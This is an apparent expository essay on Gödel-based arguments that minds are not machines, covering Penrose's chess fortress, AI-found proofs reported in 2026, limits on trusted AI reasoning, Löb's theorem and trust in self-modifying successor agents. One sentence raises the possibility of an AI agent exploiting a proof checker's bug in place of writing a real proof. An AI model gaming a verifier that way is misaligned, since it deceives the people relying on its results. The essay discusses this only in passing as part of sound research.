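Suppose a woman reads a card that says, "You will never be certain of the sentence on this card." She is certain that she is never certain of a contradiction. She reasons that if she became certain of the sentence, she would notice, and would then be certain both that she was certain of it and that she was not. Since that never happens to her, she concludes that she will never be certain of the sentence. But this is what the card says, so now she is certain of it.

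Chalmers gave a formal version, adapted from a result of the logician Martin Löb at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's reviewers. Let $\vdash A$ mean that a reasoner can assert A with complete certainty. Let B(A) be the sentence "I am certain of A", and let ⊥ be a contradiction. Chalmers made four assumptions about the reasoner:

- If $\vdash A$, then $\vdash B(A)$.
- $\vdash (B(A) \land B(A \rightarrow C)) \rightarrow B(C)$.
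- $\vdash B(A) \rightarrow B(B(A))$.
- $\vdash \neg B(\bot)$.

The first three are the conditions that a formula for provability must meet in Gödel's second theorem, with certainty in place of provability. The last says that the reasoner is certain of its own consistency. If the reasoner also knows Peano Arithmetic, it can construct a sentence G for which $\vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$. The contradiction then takes six lines, in a slightly shorter form than Chalmers's:

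1. $\vdash B(G) \rightarrow B(\neg B(G))$, because the reasoner is certain that G implies ¬B(G) and can draw the consequence.
2. $\vdash B(G) \rightarrow B(B(G))$, by the third assumption.
3. $\vdash B(G) \rightarrow B(\bot)$, because B(G) and ¬B(G) together give a contradiction.
4. $\vdash \neg B(G)$, from line 3 and the reasoner's certainty that it is consistent.
5. $\vdash G$, from line 4, since G is equivalent to ¬B(G).
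6. $\vdash B(G)$, from line 5 by the first assumption, which contradicts line 4.

This derivation does not assume that a program could produce the reasoner's beliefs, so even a nonmechanical soul would fall into the same contradiction if it met the four assumptions. Penrose derived a contradiction from a reasoner's certainty that it is sound and the supposition "I am F", and he rejected the supposition. But if the certainty leads to a contradiction on its own, the supposition may not be the source of the problem. Chalmers concluded that people may well be sound, but that they cannot know it "unassailably".

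In his article, Benacerraf derived a similar contradiction from the sentence K, "Lucas cannot prove K", by assuming that everything Lucas can prove is true. Chalmers assumed less, since his reasoner is certain only that it never believes a contradiction.

### Restricting what the reasoner asserts

Penrose thought that this conclusion was "far too drastic". He argued that the paradox arises because Chalmers lets the reasoner assert sentences of every kind. He proposed to count only what he called P-sentences, which say that a particular program never halts. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true. This reasoner can privately believe that all its assertions are true without contradiction. The troublesome sentence, "I do not believe this", is not a P-sentence for this reasoner, so it never has to assert or deny it. Penrose compared this with set theory,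 where mathematicians reason safely about many sets but run into contradictions if they allow a set of all sets.

Feferman had already complained that Penrose used "sound" in two senses, sometimes covering only P-sentences and sometimes every sentence of arithmetic. The Gödel argument needs only soundness for P-sentences, which is equivalent to consistency. Feferman also found several technical errors in the book, most of them about a stronger form of consistency that the argument did not need. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men agreed that the errors did not decide the matter.

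Penrose's imaginary reasoner shows that trust in oneself is not always contradictory, but the restriction does not seem to save his own argument. The conditional in step 5 begins "if I am F", so it is about what people can prove and is not a P-sentence. If F captures only the P-sentences that I accept, it need not contain this conditional, and step 6 fails. If F also captures such conditionals, the argument again involves sentences about the reasoner's own knowledge, which the restriction was meant to exclude.

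Logicians who have tried to formalise the argument have run into inconsistency. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, and that its premises are then inconsistent. He argued that the usual restrictions on these notions either make the reasoning invalid or bring in assumptions that a mechanist need not accept. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, proved that no consistent theory can formalise the argument straightforwardly. He found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy gives a sound argument, but he judged that argument "intuitively implausible".

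### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In his 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable for people, and that both could be true. The problems he had in mind concern whole-number solutions to equations. Krajewski explains that later mathematicians proved that, for any formal system, the claim that the system is consistent amounts to the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solution. An absolutely unsolvable problem could therefore be an equation that has no such solution, though people could never prove that it has none.

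To derive the disjunction, let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealised human mind can prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that some machine produces exactly K. Then K is the output of a sound formal system, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true sentence φ that is not in K. The negation of φ is false, so it is not in K either. The idealised mind can therefore neither prove nor refute φ.

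Gödel believed that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, though he did not claim to have proved it. He thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, it cannot be reduced to the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. He also argued that if some truths are beyond all human proof, mathematics cannot be a human creation, because a creator knows everything about what it creates. That last premise is doubtful, since people invented Go without knowing how perfect play would end.

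*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) examines how much of this logicians can prove. To reach Lucas's conclusion, one has to know which formal systems are correct. Koellner illustrates how hard this can be with Peano Arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an added axiom. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody knew whether it was consistent. An idealised mind might settle any single case like this. But no program can determine for every formal system whether it is consistent, so anyone who assumes that the mind can do this has already assumed Lucas's conclusion.

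### Knowing that one is a machine but not which one

Koellner's main results concern EA_T, a formal theory that the logician William Reinhardt and others developed. It combines Peano Arithmetic with axioms about truth and about what an idealised mind can know. This mind knows every truth of logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. These assumptions are generous, since most truths of logic, as Koellner remarks, have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. He granted them because they make the anti-mechanist's task easier, so a failure under them is stronger evidence against the argument.

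Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within this theory. He also distinguished three claims a mechanist might make. In the table, K is again the set of arithmetical sentences the mind can know, and F_e is the output of machine number e. A "K" in front of a claim means the mind can know that claim.

| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with EA_T? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mind can know. | ∃e (K = F_e) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
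| The mind can know that some machine does this. | K ∃e (K = F_e) | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can know to be its equal. | ∃e K(K = F_e) | No (Reinhardt) |

The order of the symbols makes the difference. Somebody can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one. In the same way, EA_T is consistent with an idealised mind being a machine, and even knowing that it is one, but not with its knowing which machine it is. Koellner thought that people may have correctly seen that there is no machine they could know themselves to be, and then moved without noticing to the much stronger claim that there is no machine they could be.

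EA_T even gives the mind the self-trust that Chalmers wanted to withdraw. For each sentence of the theory, the mind knows that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. The theory avoids the paradox because "the mind knows that" attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, and cannot apply to a sentence's code number, so nobody can construct the sentence "I do not know this". A reasoner that trusts itself in this limited way could still be a machine.

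Penrose's new argument does not fit into this theory, because it needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences that mention truth. Gödel had hoped that solving the paradoxes around such notions would bring "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this hope in DTK, a theory he built on Feferman's theory of truth. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. DTK also cannot prove or refute either half of the disjunction, even with stronger axioms about what the mind can prove. Koellner gave reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

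The principles that Lucas and Penrose stated are too weak to establish that the mind is not a machine, even when logicians add strong assumptions about an ideal knower. These results do not exclude an argument from other premises. Somebody might find a new and convincing axiom about human knowledge, or physical evidence that brains do something no program can.

### Incompleteness and a simulated universe

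Penrose went on to argue that if understanding is not computational, the physics of the brain cannot be either. In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino applied similar reasoning to the whole universe. Their paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, treats a final theory of quantum gravity as a formal system from which a program could derive the facts of physics. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that such a system leaves some truths unproved. They argue that reaching those truths requires a "non-algorithmic understanding", and they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because every simulation follows an algorithm.

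The conclusion does not follow from incompleteness. A simulation has to compute what happens next, which does not require proving every truth about the future. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is an example. Any laptop can run it one step at a time. Yet no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, and no sound formal system can prove every true statement of the form "this pattern never dies out". If the physics of the universe were like this, it would contain unprovable truths, and a computer with enough time and memory could still simulate it.

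## Chess positions and open problems as tests of machine insight

Penrose also made testable claims about machines. In 2017 he told The Telegraph, in remarks that ZME Science reprinted, that people can do some things with their minds that are beyond "even the most powerful supercomputer". His example was a chess position that he said a computer would misjudge despite an enormous calculation, while a person who understood it would soon see the right result. He believed that mathematicians also rely on this kind of understanding. Tests of chess programs up to 2023 and the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 now provide evidence on both subjects.

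### A draw that engines scored as a loss

The Penrose Institute, an organisation for studying consciousness through physics, published the position when it launched in March 2017. White moves first. Capital letters are White's pieces (K king, P pawn) and small letters are Black's (k king, q queen, r rook, b bishop, p pawn).

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
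4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, yet White can draw. Black can move only the bishops, because its other pieces and its pawns block one another and White's pawns hold them in. All three bishops move only on dark squares, so they can't capture White's pawns, which are on light squares, or check a king that stays on light squares. White can therefore keep moving the king between light squares until fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, when the rules allow a draw.

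White can capture either rook with a pawn, but doing so opens the wall and loses the game. Black must keep the bishops guarding c7, or White's pawn on c6 can advance twice, become a queen and give checkmate.

Penrose gave a similar explanation, saying that a chess computer "just assumes a black win because of the number of pieces and positions" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2020).

He was right about the engines of the time, which express an advantage as a number of pawns. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, an article on Chess.com, reported that Stockfish 8 gave Black a 28-pawn advantage after five minutes of calculation. ChessBase got nearly 32 pawns from Fritz 13 and nearly 25 from Houdini 5, which had searched 34 half-moves ahead. The fifty-move rule takes effect only after 100 half-moves, and three freely moving bishops multiply the lines an engine has to search.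 An engine that stops searching far short of the draw has to estimate the outcome, and its estimate depends mostly on Black's extra pieces.

The institute hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers to look for the origin of insight, according to ChessBase India. But even if people see the draw at once and engines miss it, that doesn't show that the brain does something no program can. The short human argument for the draw consists of listing the pieces that can move and checking the colours of some squares, and a programmer could write code for both steps. The position showed that engines in 2017 did not reason this way.

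### What AlphaZero learned by practising

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this more systematically in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They collected 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses, in which the weaker side can keep the stronger side out permanently. A program had to estimate whether each position was a win, a draw or a loss. The researchers did not test people on the same positions, so the size of any human lead is unknown.

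The main subject was AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then refines the estimate. A smaller version of AlphaZero got only 3.64% of the positions right.

The researchers then trained this version again, starting half of its practice games from puzzle positions but giving it no solutions. It now got 51 of the 53 right, and all 53 with more varied practice. On the 2017 position, the network's estimate was accurate even before the search began, which is probably the closest a chess program comes to seeing the answer at a glance.

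AlphaZero might have memorised the puzzles, so the researchers also kept some out of its training. It solved 15 of 17 positions held out at random, but only two of 17 when the held-out set was the 2017 position and all its variations. A defender of Penrose could fairly point to this result, since training on other fortresses mostly did not carry over to his. Zahavy and colleagues attributed the difficulty to unfamiliar positions and too little exploration, both well-known problems in machine learning. They saw "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in the puzzles.

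They also tested whether a varied team would do better than a single player. They trained ten AlphaZero players together, rewarding nine both for winning and for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the tenth only for winning. The table gives results for the larger version of AlphaZero, with conventional engines for comparison.

| Program | Positions judged correctly |
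|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.23% |
| AlphaZero | 45.28% |
| Team, with a rule for choosing one player's answer | 49.69% |
| Team member trained only to win | 50.31% |
| Team, if any of the ten players was right | 54.72% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.60% |
| Crystal, a Stockfish variant that detects fortresses | 58.49% |

The team approach helped a little. Its best score, 54.72%, counts an answer as correct if any player found it, so achieving that score in practice would require already knowing the answer. When the team had to choose one player's answer, it did no better than the member trained only to win. Stockfish 15, which has no such variety of players, did better than the team.

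Even the best engine in 2023 missed about two in five of these positions, many of which chess players had composed to fool computers. A web version of Stockfish correctly scored the 2017 position as a draw when only one of Black's three bishops was on the board, but got the score wrong with two. The second bishop seems to have misled it, since the locked pieces were exactly the same. Penrose had correctly identified a weakness in how engines judged such positions, but AlphaZero largely overcame it through practice, without any new kind of physics.

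### The open problems of 2026

Mathematics matters more to Penrose's case, because he thought mathematical understanding was beyond any computer. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) summarised *The Emperor's New Mind* as claiming that AI could never work, because the brain can capture something about Gödel's theorem that no program can. Aaronson thinks this was wrong. He wrote that by 2026 AI systems outperformed most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and nobody had needed to build self-reference into them.

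Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, traces the recent run of results to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. By the start of August the company had also published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It included versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. In September OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

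A much larger release on 6 October did include the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, which is a remarkable number but only roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so most of the work was not searching for a single exception.

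Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. Later in October it published a proof, with a Lean version, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

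A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Sutherland logged 175,187 modules without an error in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

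Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that this mattered more now that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

In December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

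The machines' share of this work varies. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That proof is therefore evidence about a person and a machine working together. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the others.

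A sceptic might also suspect that the models only recombine human ideas, and *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses on the blog Proofs and Prompts, gives some support for this. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. But he called the solutions "deeply creative" and repeated the common view that mathematicians themselves rely on a few tricks. Knowing where an old trick will unexpectedly work is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight. Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), also wrote of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers.

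If Penrose's claim is that machines cannot find deep proofs, the results of 2026 refute it. People chose many of the problems and sometimes steered the work, but the machines supplied ideas that specialists had missed for decades.

### Proof without understanding

Penrose's defenders could retreat to a claim about understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates this distinction well. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematical prose and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A rival draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written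 without AI, is 900 pages long, and mathematicians were still checking it in late November.

An unreadable proof shows that people do not yet understand why the theorem is true. It is much weaker evidence about whether Claude understood anything while looking for the proof. If understanding is defined as a conscious experience that need not affect what anyone can prove or explain, Claude might lack it altogether. But then the chess position would not have been evidence about understanding either, because the Penrose Institute offered it as a problem that people could solve and computers couldn't.

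Penrose has kept to the broader view that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, and he argued for it in a 2024 conversation that FQxI posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, was more cautious. He thought Turing's proof that no computer can solve certain well-defined problems should make people wary of assuming that digital computation can reproduce everything a brain does. That caution is reasonable, but Turing's result gives no reason to think that brains can solve those problems.

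### What solved problems cannot show

Penrose's logical argument started from a different claim, that for every consistent machine capable of enough arithmetic, there is some truth it cannot prove. This is Gödel's theorem, and no number of solved problems could refute it. Lean's rules and axioms make up a formal system, so every proof that Lean accepts is a proof within that system. If the system is consistent, none of those proofs will ever be a proof of its Gödel sentence.

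Gödel's theorem also never gave a reason to expect machines to fail at the Riemann hypothesis. Since a Lean proof exists, a program that listed every possible Lean proof would eventually have reached it, but only after a hopelessly long time. The achievement in 2026 was to find a proof in a reasonable time, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on that.

Koellner's example is Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. Anyone who trusts Lean's axioms and the programs that checked the new proof now knows that the extra axiom is true and that the system is consistent. They can conclude that the system's Gödel sentence is true, although the system cannot prove it.

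## Trusting a reasoning system, from outside and from inside

Anyone who trusts a formal system can draw conclusions that the system cannot prove, such as the truth of its Gödel sentence. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved a version of this for AI in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. If a system never errs, people who assume that it never errs can solve a problem that the system cannot.

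### Three properties that no system combines

The theorem covers any system that runs as a program, including a large language model. The system receives a problem and either answers it or says "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is right. Saying "don't know" is never an error, so a system that always says it is accurate.
- A group of people trust a system if all of them assume that it is accurate. Their assumption may come from a proof or a good track record, and it may be false.
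- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem.

Panigrahy and Sharan proved that no system has all three properties. Their definition of human-level reasoning is very strict, because a system fails it by missing a single problem. They defend it with a comparison to chess, arguing that if most players could work out a position and a supposedly human-level program could not, the program would lack some part of human thinking.

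### A program that defies the verdict

The problem they use is to determine whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for now that A always finishes and uses no randomness. Consider this program:

```
program G:
    if A(G) is "well-behaved":  loop forever
    otherwise:                  stop
```

This is Strachey's impossible program again, except that A may now output "don't know". If A labels G well-behaved, G loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never labels G well-behaved, which means that G stops and is well-behaved. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved, but A must output "don't know".

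In this simple version, nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run G, wait for A to output "don't know", and watch G stop. The full proof uses a program whose behavior nobody can determine by running it, and the proof also works if A sometimes runs forever or answers at random.

This program, Q, takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed step-by-step record of A examining P. Q first checks whether the record is genuine. If it is, and it ends with the verdict "well-behaved", Q runs P on the same two inputs and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise, Q returns 0.

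Checking a finished record takes finite time, so Q can run forever only if it runs P and P never stops. Q runs P only if A has classified P as well-behaved. If A is accurate, P then stops, so Q stops on every input.

Now suppose that A calls Q well-behaved. Someone can then give Q its own code and a genuine record of that verdict as inputs. Q has to run itself on the same inputs and return something different from its own output. It never finishes, so A's verdict was wrong. An accurate A therefore never calls Q well-behaved. If an accurate A is random, its chance of giving that verdict is zero, since any run that gave it would leave such a record.

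### Plans, networks and calibrated answers

The same argument applies to planning problems, where the task is to find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal or to prove that none do. Any run of a program is a planning problem. The states are the program's successive conditions, the only move is to take the next step, and the goal is to stop. For any accurate system without randomness, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a problem with no route to the goal. People who trust the system have a short proof of this, but the system outputs "don't know".

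In a finite network, by contrast, a system with enough time can always search every point, so the limit is on speed. For any size T, there is a network of that size on which the system must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. People who trust the system can prove in a few lines that one point is unreachable from another, and their proof does not get longer as T grows.

One could also let the system make mistakes, as long as its confidence is about right. Panigrahy and Sharan treat how often a randomised system answers "halts" as its forecast, and call the system calibrated if the forecast is within 0.25 of the true probability of halting. They describe a program that consults the system many times, estimates whether it answers "halts" more than half the time, and does the opposite. If the system answers "halts" with any positive probability, its forecast for this program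 is badly wrong. To stay calibrated, it must never answer "halts", and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99.

### The premise in the people's proof

The human proof that Q is well-behaved assumes that A is accurate. A second machine, B, could write the same proof if given that premise, and would then have solved a problem that A cannot, without any human insight. If B is also accurate, anyone who trusts B can construct a program that B misses. The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from an outsider that assumes the system is accurate, and the outsider can be a person or a machine.

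Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show "a separation between any AI system and human reasoning", and they distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. A hurried reader could still take the paper's title to claim such a separation.

The theorem could also apply to people. Suppose that a program could reproduce all the verdicts of a careful mathematician, that she is never wrong, and that a colleague trusts her completely. The colleague can prove that the program Q built from her verdicts is well-behaved, but she would be wrong to call it well-behaved. By the paper's definition, this mathematician does not have human-level reasoning. The proof is valid, but its definition of "human-level" is stricter than the usual meaning.

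The word "provably" also needs care. If people trust A because it has never been caught in an error, their conclusion about Q is only as secure as that track record. Strictly, they have proved only that Q is well-behaved if A is accurate. A can prove this conditional too, as in Putnam's objection to Lucas, but A cannot give a conditional answer in this task.

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider training the system to get Q right. They correctly note that the upgraded system has its own version of Q, just as each of the mechanist's improved machines had its own Gödel sentence.

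Engineers might try to remove the difference by giving A the premise that it is accurate. With this premise, A could follow the people's proof and conclude that Q is well-behaved. But Q is built from A as it now is, including the premise, so the conclusion would be wrong. A's use of the premise thus makes it false, although it was true and useful when only people relied on it.

### Löb's theorem

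A result that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how general this problem is. Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem, and let φ be any sentence. F's trust in its own proofs of φ is the sentence

$$\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which means "if F proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem states that F proves this sentence only if F also proves φ.

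F can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable only if F already proves φ, in which case the result adds nothing to what F can prove. This is surprising, because it seems like something any sensible reasoner would accept about its own methods.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in four steps:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to F as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove φ.
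3. F fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, and F has enough arithmetic to prove this equivalence. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By the second theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. Adding "not φ" to F leads to a contradiction, so F proves φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to Cons(F), and F can prove Cons(F) only if it also proves 0 = 1.

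Löb's theorem implies that a system that proved its own reliability for every sentence would prove every sentence, including the false ones. Trusting a sound system F from outside is safe, because adding "if F proves φ, then φ" to F for every φ produces another sound system. The new system proves all of these statements about F, but not all of the corresponding statements about itself. Löb's theorem can also help some programs cooperate with programs whose code they can read.

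### Handing over to a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to self-improving machines. It describes an agent, the parent, that builds a better version of itself, the child. Both reason in the same formal system F, and the child takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe.

The parent can read the child's code and prove that the child will take an action only if F proves that the action is safe. To conclude that whatever the child does will be safe, the parent also needs to prove "if F proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. The parent would therefore have to go through the child's decisions in advance, which would leave little point in building a child that reasons better than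 the parent.

An agent has a similar problem trusting its own past reasoning. Suppose it proves a theorem, deletes the proof to save memory, and keeps a note that the proof existed. From the note it can conclude that F proves the theorem, but it can't use the theorem without finding the proof again.

A parent with stronger axioms can trust a child with weaker ones. For example, a parent that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent can trust a child that uses Peano Arithmetic alone, at least for claims that a program could refute by finding one counterexample. But every generation is then weaker than the one before, and the extra axioms eventually run out. This happens even if the first parent has infinitely many of them, because any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

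Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle, both with odd side effects. One is an endless chain of systems, where system n trusts system n+1 unless the number n codes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, no number codes such a proof, so every system trusts the next. But the systems would contradict themselves if they could prove that no such number exists, and they avoid this only by proving, falsely, that set theory is inconsistent.

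The other method adds an unknown number k to the agent's language. The agent trusts its child as long as k is above zero, and k goes down by one with each generation. People outside the system can prove that k may be as large as they like, but it is hard to say what k would mean to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not propose either method as a design for a real machine.

Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. This is encouraging, because people rarely have proofs that their students or their future selves will act well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first theorems for such agents. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action it would have been best to commit to before learning anything about the situation.

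One theorem covers an agent that decides in advance what it will do in every situation. If rewards depend only on how the agent behaves, it never strictly prefers a plan that changes its own code, since some plan without the change produces the same behaviour. The theorem's authors found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has fixed everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

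Demski and colleagues had to assume that the decisions of an agent that makes one decision at a time never work against each other. In their example of how this can fail, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too and gets only $5. Excluding such cases comes close to assuming the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain, and Demski and colleagues call their assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Probability removes Löb's obstacle, but the agent still needs some reason to trust its successor.

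### Confidence in consistency without a proof

A program can at least have good reason to be confident that a formal system is consistent. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it finds more proofs.

The idea comes from betting markets. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the price of a share is the probability the program assigns to the sentence. Hypothetical traders, each using a reasonably fast program, look for patterns in the prices. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce such prices.

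If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then for larger and larger N, the sentences "no proof of a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic has at most N symbols" are all true, and a long enough search can confirm each one. A trader could buy shares in these sentences whenever they were cheap and collect a dollar on each. The prices have to rise towards a dollar to prevent unlimited profits.

The program therefore learns to assign high probability to the claim that even enormous proofs contain no contradiction, long before it could check them. The length of these proofs can grow each day as fast as any computable function. The same holds for proofs in any consistent theory, including theories stronger than the program's own. For instance, a logical inductor that reasons in Peano Arithmetic can learn the same about proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if ZFC is consistent.

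This matters for Lucas's argument, which required him to know that the machine's system was consistent. People trust set theory partly because mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction, and a program can learn from that kind of evidence too. People also have an intuitive picture of what sets are, which probably makes them more confident. Logical induction does not require such a picture, but Frege had one too, and his system was inconsistent.

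The program could be fooled in the same way by a system whose shortest contradiction is extremely long. The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how long the learning takes, and the algorithm is much too slow to run in practice. The theorem shows what a computable reasoner can do in principle, which is the question Lucas's argument raises.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider it reasonable to object that the program learns only about searches for contradictions, not about the axioms themselves. This evidence is still relevant, because a system is consistent exactly when no such search ever succeeds. A more serious limitation is that trust in proofs of each finite length is not the same as certainty about all lengths at once. Peano Arithmetic does not prove Cons(PA), its own consistency statement, so a logical inductor's probability for that single sentence never approaches 1. Lucas would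 say that he is certain of it, but people can easily feel certain without good reason.

### Consistency as a series of statements

In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a survey of recent work, the logician Sergei Artemov claims that Peano Arithmetic can prove its own consistency once consistency is properly understood. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the single sentence Cons(PA) expresses what mathematicians originally meant by consistency.

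Cons(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov replaces it with an endless series of sentences, "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. He attributes this version to the mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary means.

If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it proves each statement in the series by a finite check. But proving statements one at a time never covers them all, so Artemov uses what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program that produces a proof of any statement in the series, and a single proof in Peano Arithmetic that this program always succeeds.

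*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) gives such a proof. Given a derivation, Artemov's selector first finds how complex its formulas are. No formula of arithmetic can define truth for every sentence of arithmetic, but for each level of complexity, some formula defines truth up to that level. Using the formula for the derivation's level, the selector shows that the axioms used are true and that each step preserves truth. Every line is therefore true, and since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation does not end with 0 = 1.

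The survey also applies the method to $T_\omega$, the system that the iterated consistency statements produce. Any derivation in $T_\omega$ uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some earlier system $T_n$. Since Cons($T_n$) is an axiom of $T_\omega$, $T_\omega$ can prove that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. It can do this for each of its own derivations, although it does not prove Cons($T_\omega$).

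Write Proof(x, 0=1) for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". Peano Arithmetic proves

$$\forall x\ \mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner \neg\mathrm{Proof}(\dot{x},\, 0{=}1) \urcorner),$$

which means that for every number x, Peano Arithmetic proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. (The dot means that the numeral for x goes into the sentence.) If it is consistent, it does not prove

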